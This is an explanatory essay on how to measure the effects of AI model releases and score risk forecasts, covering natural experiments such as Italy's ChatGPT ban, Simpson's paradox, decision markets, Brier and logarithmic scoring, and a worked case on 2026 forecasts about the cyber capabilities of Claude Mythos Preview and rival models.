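Interruptions avoid this problem, because users don't choose when they lose access. Researchers can use a method called difference-in-differences, which takes the change among people who lost access and subtracts the change among similar people who kept it. If programmers' output falls by 8 percent in a country that bans a model and by 2 percent in a neighboring country that doesn't, the estimated effect of the ban is a fall of 6 percentage points. The researchers have to assume that, without the ban, output would have changed by the same percentage in both countries.

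### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and it lifted the ban at the end of the month. Economists could measure what happened to programmers because many programmers work on GitHub, a website that publicly records the date and author of each change to shared code.

Within three weeks of Italy's ChatGPT ban, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) estimated its effect in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*. They compared over 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France and reported that Italian output fell by around 50 percent for two business days before recovering. The 50 percent figure is for one measure, the chance that a programmer who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile would publish a new version of a program that day. This chance averaged 2.4 percent, and the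 ban cut it by an estimated 1.2 points. They tested four measures on two groups of users, and this was the only one of the eight results for those days that was statistically significant. Even if a ban has no effect, eight independent tests have about a one in three chance of producing at least one such result.

A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered more than 36,000 people, added Spain, and compared the four working days before the ban with the four after it. This time they found no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced programmers, but less experienced ones became about 10 percent more likely to do some visible work in the first two business days after the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes.

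*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied the same ban over a longer period, from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it, using data on 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal. It estimates that losing ChatGPT lowered productivity by 6.4 percent and that having it raised beginners' productivity the most.

The two most recent studies reach opposite conclusions about whether ChatGPT helped or hindered beginners. Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days are too short to judge software projects, which go through repeated rounds of design, coding and testing. That is a good reason to use the longer period if the aim is to measure a lasting effect, but four months also leaves more time for something unrelated to happen in one country and not the others. The studies also use different definitions of output. Someone who had predicted that the ban would hurt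 Italian programmers could cite Bonabi and colleagues as proof, and a critic could answer with Kreitmeir and Raschky.

The studies come closest to estimating what ChatGPT added to the available alternatives, which is the right comparison for judging a single model. None of them shows what a world without AI would look like. During the ban, Italians could still use GitHub Copilot, an AI tool for programmers, and Kreitmeir and Raschky found that more of them looked for ways around the ban.

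### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The US order of June 2026 caused another interruption, in which Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. If it had cut off only foreign nationals, Americans could have served as the comparison group. The US government allowed some "trusted" American firms to use Mythos again after two weeks, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Wider access began to return on 1 July, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

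No country was available for comparison, so *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared users of different models. Fable was available for only three days before the suspension, and in that time 297 GitHub users named it in at least one proposed code change. The comparison group was 8,908 people who used Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, and never named Fable. Hua measured how many of each group's proposed changes became part of a project within seven days.

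That share was 1.4 percentage points higher when the 297 had access to Fable than during the suspension, after subtracting the change in the comparison group. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −1.4 to +4.3 points, so the result is compatible with a small loss, no effect or a modest gain. Hua also compared the suspension with the weeks before Fable came out. Nobody had the model in either period, so the difference should have been close to zero. The estimate was −2.6 points, with an interval that includes zero, which shows how much chance variation there is in the data.

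People with access to the model also did not always use it. Fable users named it in 82 percent of their changes before the suspension and in 27 percent after it came back. For changes that people made with Fable, Hua estimates a gain of 2.7 points, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0.

The study's main strength is its baseline. During the suspension, most of these people switched to Opus 4.8, which had scored about 11 points lower on a standard coding test. Hua therefore measured what releasing Fable added over the next best model, rather than over working without AI.

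The measure of success is much weaker. Before Fable existed, 93 percent of the group's changes already went through within a week, so even a perfect model could have raised the share by only 7 points. In a sample of about 2,000 changes, almost all the completed ones went through because their authors personally approved them. A developer who finished a job in six hours without Fable and one hour with it would look the same in both periods. Hua acknowledges that the study doesn't measure time saved. The study is good evidence against a large change in how often people complete what they propose, but weaker evidence for the broader conclusion in its title.

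Hua studied productivity, not misuse. A similar study of cyberattacks would be much harder. Programmers leave public, dated records that name the model, but attackers hide what they use, and reports of their attacks may take months to appear. Nineteen days would probably be too short to show any effect.

### What public weights rule out

Neither of these studies would have been possible for an open-weight model. People everywhere can download the weights on the same day, and no authority can take them away for a month and then give them back. A national ban wouldn't create a useful comparison either. If Italy outlawed an open-weight model, gangs abroad could still use it to attack Italian hospitals, so Italian and French hospitals might suffer equally even if the model was doing great damage in both.

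Researchers can still compare activities that a model helps with to different degrees. Suppose a new open-weight model is the first to write good Hungarian. After its release, phishing emails in Hungarian rise from 100,000 to 180,000 a month, while those in English, which older models already wrote well, rise from 1 million to 1.2 million. If Hungarian phishing would otherwise have grown by the same 20 percent, to 120,000, the model added about 60,000 emails a month. But if the model also increased phishing in English, this estimate is too low, because the 20 percent growth includes part of the model's effect. This kind of study can detect the effect on Hungarian phishing and still miss most of the model's effect worldwide.

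Controlled trials work for both open and closed models, because researchers randomly assign who gets help from the model. Bonabi and colleagues cite two trials of coding assistants that found large gains. Programmers with GitHub Copilot finished a task about 56 percent faster in one, and completed about 26 percent more tasks in the other, which took place at two companies. Researchers can also choose the comparison. In the laboratory trial with novices, both groups had the internet and one also had language models. To estimate what a new release adds, researchers would give the group without them last year's models instead.

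But trials cover only part of the path from a release to its consequences. Hua notes that participants know someone is studying them, often don't use the tool they are supposed to, and usually work on tasks the researchers chose. In a trial about misuse, the participants are also volunteers rather than criminals. Such a trial can show whether a model makes a task easier, but not how many people will attempt it or what their targets will do to protect themselves.

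### Why separate forecasts don't give the effect

A forecaster might try to avoid these difficulties by giving two probabilities, one for harm if the developer releases a model and one for harm if it doesn't. Subtracting one from the other can give the wrong estimate of the release's effect, even when both forecasts are perfectly accurate.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 models, 20 percent are dangerous. Developers usually recognise the danger, so they release only 10 percent of the dangerous models but 90 percent of the others. Harm follows in 20 percent of cases when a dangerous model is released. When one is withheld, harm still follows in 10 percent of cases, because the weights may leak or a rival may build something similar. For the other models, the figures are 2 percent with a release and 1 percent without.

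| | Released | Harm follows | Withheld | Harm follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 200 | 40 (20%) | 1,800 | 180 (10%) |
| Other models | 7,200 | 144 (2%) | 800 | 8 (1%) |
| All models | 7,400 | 184 (2.5%) | 2,600 | 188 (7.2%) |

A forecaster who can't tell which models are dangerous should put the probability of harm at 2.5 percent for a released model and 7.2 percent for a withheld one. Over many cases, she would be well calibrated. Release doubles the risk for every model in the table. Harm would follow in 5.6 percent of cases if developers released all 10,000 models, and in 2.8 percent if they withheld them all. But someone who subtracted her forecasts would conclude that releasing a model lowers the risk by almost five percentage points.

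The difference between the two forecasts has the wrong sign because they describe different sets of models. Most of the withheld models are dangerous, and hardly any of the released ones are. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It disappears if the forecaster knows as much as the developer, because she would then forecast 20 percent and 10 percent for a model she knows to be dangerous.

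The same caution applies to forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 1 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if progress is slow, and a 5 percent chance if it is rapid. Some of that difference may come from whatever would make progress rapid, rather than from the speed itself. An arms race between governments, for instance, could speed up AI and weaken the rules on its use. The institute says only that such questions help "partially identify" the added risk from rapid progress.

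### Betting on decisions

Economists and bloggers have argued for years about this problem in decision markets, an idea that the economist Robin Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, traces to an article he published in 1999. In these markets, people bet on what will happen under each of two options, such as keeping or firing a company's chief executive. When the company chooses one, everyone who bet on the other gets their money back. The prices are supposed to show in advance which option would turn out better.

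In 2022 the blogger Dynomight argued in *Prediction market does not imply causation* that market prices conditional on a decision show only which outcomes tend to accompany it. In one of the post's examples, a betting site put the chance that anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat that year at 18 percent if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and its prices implied 5.4 percent if NATO didn't. Dynomight thought a no-fly zone probably would raise the risk. But part of the difference could arise because only unusually aggressive leaders would declare one, and such leaders might also send tanks.

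A later post, *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, compares this with research on vitamin D. People with high levels are about 56 percent as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D helps a little at most.

Hanson accepts that prices can mislead, but says this happens when people bet before new information appears and somebody then uses that information to decide. Dynomight proposed a coin game that shows how. Coin A has a 60 percent chance of landing heads. Coin B always lands the same way, with a 59 percent chance that it is heads. The organiser reveals which way coin B lands a day before betting closes, then flips whichever coin has the higher price and cancels all bets on the other. Coin A starts out slightly more likely to land heads, but traders realise that the organiser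 will flip coin B only if it always lands heads, so they can safely pay almost the full prize for a bet on it. When Bolton Bailey tried this with real traders, they bid coin B far above coin A.

AI releases often follow the order that Hanson warns about, in which people forecast harm months before the developer finishes its safety tests and decides whether to release the model. "Harm if released" therefore means harm in the cases where the tests went well.

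Hanson's solution is to hold the market just before the decision and to let people with inside information trade. When nobody knows the date of the decision, the organisers can run a new market at each possible date, with waiting as one of the options. An AI developer could similarly publish its test results and give forecasters a week to respond before it decides. This would help a lot, but the developer might have to keep some results secret, such as instructions for a weapon, and the employees who know them may own shares whose value depends on a launch.

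Hanson and Dynomight agree that randomising decisions would solve the problem. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. On 1 to 19, everyone gets their money back and the decision-maker does as she likes, including following the market. On a 20, the bets count and she flips a coin to decide. Traders can win or lose only when she flips the coin, so they have no reason to consider why she might choose one option over the other. The prices for the two options then differ only by the effect traders expect the decision to have.

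No responsible company would decide at random whether to release the weights of a model it believed to be dangerous, since it couldn't undo a release. Measuring the effect directly would also take far too many random decisions. Researchers would need about 800 random releases and 800 random refusals to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between 2.8 and 5.6 percent in the example above. Decision markets need far fewer, because the occasional random decision is there to make people bet on the effect of the release. A developer could also randomise something less drastic, such as whether to release a low-risk model this month or in three months. That would measure the effect of a delay, which is often what the developer is choosing.

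Another option is to count a forecast only if chance decides the event it depends on. Hanson, for example, has suggested an election market that pays out only when the vote is almost tied. For AI, forecasters could predict what would happen if a model's weights leaked. Leaks aren't perfectly random, since thieves prefer valuable models, but they don't depend on the developer judging the model safe.

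### Warnings that change the outcome

A forecast can also change what it predicts. Suppose a researcher announces a 30 percent chance that criminals will use a new model to attack at least 20 of a country's 1,000 hospitals within a year. Alarmed, 600 of the hospitals repair their systems. By the end of the year, criminals have attacked 3 of those 600 and 12 of the 400 that did nothing. The total is 15, so the predicted event didn't happen.

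The hospitals that ignored the warning give some idea of what would have happened without it. Criminals attacked 3 percent of them. At that rate, there would have been 30 attacks nationwide, which suggests that the repairs prevented about 15. This is probably an overestimate, because hospitals that respond quickly to warnings are likely to be more careful in other ways too. The comparison is still better evidence than the national total.

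The researcher can make scoring easier by saying whether her 30 percent allows for people's reactions. If it does, the forecast is scored against the national total. If it applies only as long as hospitals don't respond, it is void once they do. Some participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey allowed for reactions, expecting smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Their estimates would be too low if governments read them, felt reassured and did nothing.

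Withholding a model can also prompt others to release similar ones. Clark suspects that OpenAI's slow release of GPT-2 made people more eager to build and publish models like it, such as Salesforce's CTRL, OpenGPT-2 and GROVER. He thinks there would have been fewer copies if OpenAI had simply published GPT-2, because fewer people would have wanted to "prove us wrong".

This is plausible, but it is a counterfactual guess by someone who took part in the decision. The three models show that people copied GPT-2, but not why. GROVER's developers presented it as a defence against machine-written fake news. That was a good reason to build it whatever OpenAI did, although OpenAI's warning may have made the subject seem more urgent.

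If Clark is right, withholding a model prevents less harm than it seems to. In the first example, a rival published an equally good model after six months, so withholding the original would have prevented 36 attacks. If the decision to withhold had led the rival to finish in three months instead, it would have prevented only 18.

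## Calculating a score and what it can prove

Scoring a set of forecasts takes only simple arithmetic once a judge has resolved them, but the scores are hard to interpret because a good one may come from luck or easy questions as well as from good judgement.

### Two ways to score a probability

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster stated, p, and the outcome, x, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

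Brier score = (p − x)²

The logarithmic score uses only the probability she gave to what actually happened:

logarithmic score = −ln(p) if the event happened, −ln(1 − p) if it didn't

Lower scores are better under both rules. A forecast of 20 percent gets a Brier score of 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does. Its logarithmic scores in the same two cases are 0.22 and 1.61. To score several forecasts, people average their scores.

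Because the Brier score squares the difference between probability and outcome, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. Suppose she believes that an attack is 20 percent likely. If the scorer used the plain difference, saying 20 percent would give her an expected score of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, and saying zero would give 0.20. Lower scores are better, so she would do better by hiding her belief. Under the Brier score, saying 20 percent is better, with an expected score of 0.16 compared with 0.20 for saying zero.

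This holds for any belief. If she believes the probability is q and states p, her expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

She can't change the last term, and (p − q)² is smallest when p equals q. Her expected logarithmic score is −q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which is also lowest when p equals q. Rules with this property are called proper, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes these two as the best-known examples. The proof assumes she wants the best score on average. If only the winner of a contest gets a prize, she may do better with a bold guess she doesn't believe.

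The scoring rules differ most on near-certain forecasts. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it a 1 percent chance and another gave it 0.1 percent, their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.980 and 0.998. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9, and anyone who gave the event zero chance gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score.

### One surprise can reverse a ranking

Here are two invented forecasters, Vera and Omar, on five questions about an open-weight model in the year after its release:

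| Event within a year | Vera | Omar | Happened? | Vera's Brier score | Omar's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes a version without safeguards | 90% | 80% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Another open-weight model overtakes it | 80% | 70% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| At least 100 research papers use its weights | 90% | 70% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| A national government bans it | 30% | 40% | No | 0.09 | 0.16 |
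| Attackers use it to shut down a hospital for a day | 2% | 20% | No | 0.0004 | 0.04 |
| Average | | | | 0.03 | 0.08 |

Vera is clearly ahead. But if attackers had shut down one hospital, her average would have been 0.22 and Omar's 0.20, and he would have won despite doing worse on everything else. Their order on the logarithmic score would also have reversed, with Vera's average rising from 0.16 to 0.94 and Omar's from 0.33 to 0.61.

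Even if the real chance of such an attack was 20 percent, as Omar said, Vera would win four times in five.

Scorers should choose the scoring rule in advance, because the Brier and logarithmic scores can produce different winners. If Omar had given the hospital attack a 10 percent chance and it had happened, he would have lost on the Brier score and won on the logarithmic one.

A score also means little without something to compare it with. Someone who gives 1 percent to each of 100 disasters, none of which happens, gets an excellent Brier score of 0.0001, but could have done so without reading the questions. The same problem arose in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about dangers from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers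 the first 38 questions to resolve. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas on these questions, one predicting no change and one continuing the current trend, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

### Why two quiet years prove so little

The Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity panel put the risk of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028 at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI could match top virologists on a test. Suppose one person uses the lower figure as the risk for every year, and another uses the higher one.

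A year without an epidemic is 0.997 / 0.985, or about 1.012, times as likely on the lower forecast as on the higher one. That is how strongly one quiet year counts in favour of the lower forecast. Each further quiet year multiplies the total by 1.012 again. To reach odds of 20 to 1 from an even start takes

ln(20) / ln(0.997 / 0.985) ≈ 247 years

If one forecast puts the chance of an epidemic at 1.5% a year and another puts it at 0.3%, a single epidemic favours the higher forecast by 5 to 1. It would then take about 133 years without an epidemic to cancel that evidence.

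After two quiet years the factor is only 1.025, so a person who began undecided would now be 50.6 percent confident in the lower forecast. The quiet years are therefore almost no evidence against such a warning. They don't support it either, because although the person who said 1.5 percent can fairly say he expected them, so did everyone who gave a lower number.

It is much easier to refute a more alarming warning. The table compares several yearly forecasts with one of 0.3 percent:

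| Higher forecast | Quiet years needed for odds of 20 to 1 against it |
|---|---|
| 1.5% | about 247 |
| 5% | about 62 |
| 20% | about 14 |
| 50% | about 4 |

For harms that victims hide or report late, a quiet record is even weaker evidence.

Scorers can sometimes speed this up by pooling similar cases. If 0.3 and 1.5 percent were the yearly chances of a ruinous attack on a country's power grid, and 50 countries faced that risk independently, five years without an attack would be enough. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) uses old forecasts about national borders and about which countries would have nuclear weapons, where changes are rare but there are many countries to watch. A pandemic that spreads everywhere can't be split into independent cases like this.

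### Many forecasts, few separate tests

Pooling works only if the cases are independent, and forecasts about AI usually aren't. *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (Axios, 2026) reports a study in which experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts". No judge could decide whether such intangible impacts had occurred without further rules.

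If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of getting through the five years without any of these catastrophes would be at most 0.9¹⁸, or 15 percent, so reaching 2030 without one would be a fairly bad sign for the experts' forecasts. But if all 18 depend on one thing, such as whether AI becomes far more capable, that chance could be as high as 90 percent, and we would learn very little from the same outcome.

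Release forecasts overlap in the same way. Someone might make ten predictions about ten countries' hospitals, all involving the same model, the same few gangs and the same year. If police arrest one gang or a software company repairs one flaw, all ten may fail together. When the scores on any two of n forecasts have a correlation of r, their average is about as informative as this many independent forecasts:

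n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 20 forecasts and a correlation of 0.3, that is about three.

This happened in the 2022 tournament. Four of its resolved questions were about AI's results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI did better on all four than most participants expected. The superforecasters had given the actual results probabilities of 9.3, 7.2, 20.1 and 2.3 percent, and the domain experts 21.4, 25, 43.5 and 8.6 percent. Multiplying each group's probabilities, as if the questions were independent, favours the experts by about 65 to 1. But anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI progress would have given all four results too low a probability. If that was the only mistake, the four results together are closer to the evidence from a single question, and each question alone favours the experts by only between 2 and 4 to 1.

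### Which predictions people remember

Most public forecasts never go through a forecasting tournament, and people remember the ones that suit them. For example, a critic of open weights might recall that a researcher correctly warned of a rise in cyberattacks, while a supporter recalls her warning about an election that passed quietly. Both can quote her accurately, but recalling one selected forecast doesn't score her record.

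Even a neutral observer can misjudge forecasters by noticing only the successful ones. If 100 people each answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, there is about a two in three chance that at least one of them gets nine or more right. Journalists may then ask that person about the next release, even though the record was luck.

Either side of an argument about whether forecasters are too cautious about technology could quote the tournament's results, because its forecasters underestimated AI but overestimated green technology. For example, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. To avoid choosing convenient examples, a scorer has to collect all of a person's forecasts on a subject, including the dull ones, before checking any of them.

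Waiting for forecasts to resolve creates another kind of selection. In mid-2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its AI panel how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62 percent, the median superforecaster 70 percent, and the median member of the public 35 percent. The question can resolve yes as soon as such an event happens, but it can't resolve no until 2051. So for decades, anyone who scores forecasts of this kind as they resolve will be scoring only those where the event happened.

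The final result won't be strong evidence of who had the better judgement, either. If the event happens, the evidence will favour the experts over the public by 62 to 35, or less than 2 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence will favour the public by about the same ratio.

The experts did give some earlier dates. They thought that if the event happens at all, there is an even chance it happens by 2035. A single person with these views should put the chance of the event by 2035 at 31 percent, and if it hasn't happened by then, she should lower her forecast for 2050 from 62 to about 45 percent. Checking whether she does so would test her consistency, but not her accuracy.

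Even a proper scoring rule may not encourage honest predictions about the worst disasters. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, compares this to asking an employee whether her firm will go bankrupt. If she gets her bonus only when the firm survives, she has a strong incentive to say there is no risk. People also have little reason to care about a prize that arrives after a global catastrophe.

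### Scoring the steps on the way

Even when an outcome is too distant to score, predictions about the steps that might lead to it may be scorable. The biosecurity panel was badly wrong about how soon AI would match the virologists, and scorers could establish this without waiting for an epidemic.

If we use such results to decide whom to trust about the disaster, we assume that people who are good at predicting the early steps are also good at predicting what follows. Results from the 2022 tournament didn't support this assumption. The correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. The more accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried than the others, so their record couldn't settle the disagreement about those risks.

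An intermediate step is more useful to forecast if forecasters say beforehand how its result would change their minds. Between 2022 and 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute studied risks from advanced AI using "conditional trees", a method of finding questions whose answers would change a forecast. For example, a forecaster might put the chance of a disaster at 2 percent overall, 5 percent if models pass a certain laboratory trial, and 1 percent if they don't. For these figures to be consistent, she must think a pass is 25 percent likely, and someone can score that forecast. If models pass and she stays at 2 percent, people can ask her why. But if she is wrong about how much the trial matters, her estimate for the disaster can be wrong even if she forecasts the trial perfectly.

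### Counting near misses

Near misses are more common than disasters, so they provide evidence sooner. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) reports that the AI Incident Database already includes cases that "nearly caused harm".

If there are 50 near misses for every epidemic, a yearly epidemic risk of 0.3 percent implies 0.15 near misses a year, and a risk of 1.5 percent implies 0.75. Five years without a near miss would then favour the lower forecast by 20 to 1. Reaching the same ratio by counting only epidemics would take 247 years without one.

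The ratio of 50 near misses to each epidemic is an assumption. If there are only ten, the test takes 25 years. Nobody can measure the ratio for a disaster that has never happened, and it may change because people fix weaknesses after a scare. Near misses are also easier to hide than disasters, and people disagree about what they mean. If police catch a man who used a model to plan an attack, some people will see a narrow escape and others will see proof that the safeguards work.

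Forecasters can also learn from near misses only about dangers that have already come close. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) warn in *Dark Speculation* against inferring future risks from past experience alone. They suggest that one group should write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters should estimate how likely and costly each one is. US insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one official exercise, they had to estimate their losses from a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. This method produces clear numbers for events that have never happened, but no outcome is likely to show whether the numbers were right.

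### Grading forecasters against each other

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method for scoring predictions on questions that may never have an answer. An organiser recruits people with good track records, divides them into two separate teams, and rewards each person for getting close to the other team's median. If a forecaster expects the other team to work hard and judge well, her best guess at their median is also her best guess at the truth.

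An organiser could use this method to estimate the effect of a release by asking both teams how many ransomware attacks there would be next year as things stand, and how many if a developer published a particular model's weights today. Karger and colleagues told their forecasters to assume that a policy took effect immediately and that nothing else changed, so that nobody would treat the decision to adopt it as evidence about the circumstances that led to it.

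They tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who answered ten questions about topics such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases four weeks ahead. People who could win a prize for matching a panel of superforecasters were about as accurate as people who could win one for a good Brier score. Both groups beat a third group, whose answers didn't affect their chance of a prize. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of each forecast, the matching group did slightly worse than the Brier group. Lehmann points out that the participants were trying to match people they had reason to trust more than themselves, so the result may not hold for two teams of equals.

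In August 2020, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of skilled forecasters how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. They also forecast total deaths without any new policy, and those forecasts could be checked. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, but the actual number was almost 379,000. For 2021 it was about 110,000, but 317,000 people had died by late September. The ranking may still be right, but the teams' agreement doesn't prove it.

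The method also gives people a reason to leave out what only they know. In Lehmann's example, someone is rewarded for describing a picture in the same words as a stranger. She recognises an Iberian lynx but writes "lynx" because the stranger probably won't know the species. A biologist who knows of an unpublished danger faces the same choice. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams. This won't help if the information is secret, but if each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 percent chance of finding it, there is only a 0.5 percent chance that all of them miss it.

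Forecasters can also score well by all settling on an easy answer, such as the first figure in a web search, or they can cheat by agreeing on answers with a friend on the other team. Karger and colleagues recommend keeping teams anonymous and choosing forecasters who care about their reputations. Even so, in an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 study, seven of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes not reported exactly what they believed.

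Readers can easily mistake a forecast of other people's opinions for a forecast of events. In one of its surveys, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of its panel would describe AI progress as "rapid" in 2030. Its report then gave the average answer, 23 percent, as the chance of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, shows why the two differ. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23 percent chance, and thinks the panel has a 90 percent chance of choosing "rapid" if it happens and a 20 percent chance if it doesn't. The forecaster should then give a 36 percent chance that the panel chooses "rapid". The institute corrected its wording.

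Someone can predict other people's views well without understanding their arguments. People often assume that others think as they do, and that assumption works well for anyone whose views happen to be typical. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters in the best fifth at predicting others' views put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4 percent, against 7 percent in the worst fifth. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that the best predictors plausibly understand their opponents' arguments best, which would be a reason to prefer their lower figure, but their views may just have been more typical.

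The choice of whom to match may matter most when experts disagree. The tournament's specialists were more pessimistic than its superforecasters, especially about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. A forecaster trying to match the specialists would have had to give a higher number than one trying to match the superforecasters, whatever she believed herself.

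## Worked case: the April 2026 forecasts about Claude Mythos Preview

The April 2026 forecasts about Claude Mythos Preview are a good test of the steps described so far. Several had dates, the most precise came due in October, and government institutes in three countries and several private groups have since tested the models in question.

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April but did not release it to the public. In the company's own tests, the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It could often also write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give more than 40 companies, including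 Apple, Google and Microsoft, early access and $100 million in credits so that they could repair their software before others had such a model.

### The forecasts

Anthropic justified the restriction with its own forecast that it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate" and that the fallout "could be severe". It gave no date or probability for either.

Alex Stamos, chief product officer of the security firm Corridor and former head of security at Facebook, did give a timeframe. He told Platformer that open-weight models would "catch up to the foundation models in bug finding" in "something like six months". After that, he said, "every ransomware actor" would be able to find bugs and turn them into weapons at minimal cost and "without leaving traces for law enforcement to find".

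Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous abilities in its models, expected other AI companies to release models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's in six to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*. He didn't limit this to open-weight models, so a closed model from a rival would count.

Nathan Lambert thought the alarm about open weights was misguided. He wrote in his newsletter, Interconnects, that he didn't expect an open-weight Mythos "this year", but he was less sure how bad one would be. In his post *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he asked how much of the most important software people could fix with months of private access to Mythos, and what would never get fixed.

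### Rivals arrived within weeks

Graham's forecast is the easiest to check. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later in April, and AISI ran both models on its hardest hacking tasks. Digital Today gives average success rates of 71.4 percent for GPT-5.5 and 68.6 percent for Mythos, which are nearly equal. GPT-5.5 was also the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated network attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

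On these tests Graham was wrong, because he gave rivals a minimum of six months and one needed only a few weeks. His error understated the danger, whereas critics often accuse developers of exaggerating how dangerous their models are. The error was also avoidable, since Axios reported on the day of the announcement, citing an unnamed source, that OpenAI was already finishing a similar model.

A stricter scorer might require a rival to at least equal Mythos on Epoch AI's cyber index, which combines results from several tests into one number. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Mythos scores 165 and GPT-5.5 scores 162. OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra scores 171 and was out by late October, close to the early end of Graham's range. So he was either five months too slow or roughly right, depending on how close to Mythos a rival must be to count as "similar".

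### Which models did open weights have to catch?

Six months from 7 April is 7 October, but Stamos's forecast was for "something like" six months, so the date needs some tolerance. Mullins's team allowed 30 percent of the forecast period either way when it graded old technology forecasts. By that rule, Stamos's window ran from mid-August to the beginning of December and has just closed.

Stamos evidently meant closed models by "the foundation models", but he didn't say which. The ones that the public could use in April were easy to match. AISI found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on short hacking tasks as Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model in early April. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also found the two models comparable. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), two security firms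 put GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models at finding vulnerabilities. If Stamos meant the public models, GLM-5.2 caught up in about ten weeks, and he overestimated how much time defenders had.

His warning could also refer to whichever closed models are best at the time. Those models keep improving, and by October the best of them scored 171 on Epoch AI's index, while the best open-weight model scored 160. An open-weight model that always trails by six months would never catch up, so his warning would make little sense on this reading.

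He most likely meant Mythos itself, since he was commenting on its announcement. The model to compare with it is GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security firms access in the meantime. The weights came out a little under five months after Mythos, within Stamos's window.

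### The verdict depends on the test

Z.ai published results for its own and other companies' models on the page for *GLM-5.3*. The table lists three of these results alongside Epoch AI's index and a joint British and American test.

| Test | What the model has to do | Best open-weight result | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Find known flaws | GLM-5.3: 84.5% | Fable 5: 83.8%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 83.6% |
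| ExploitBench | Turn flaws in part of the Chrome browser into attacks | GLM-5.3: 54.4% | Fable 5: 78.0%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 76.5% |
| ExploitGym | Complete as many of 869 attack tasks as possible, with six hours for each | GLM-5.3: 130 | Fable 5: 247; GPT-5.6 Sol: 293 |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | Combined score | GLM-5.3: 160 | Mythos Preview: 165; Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra: 171 |
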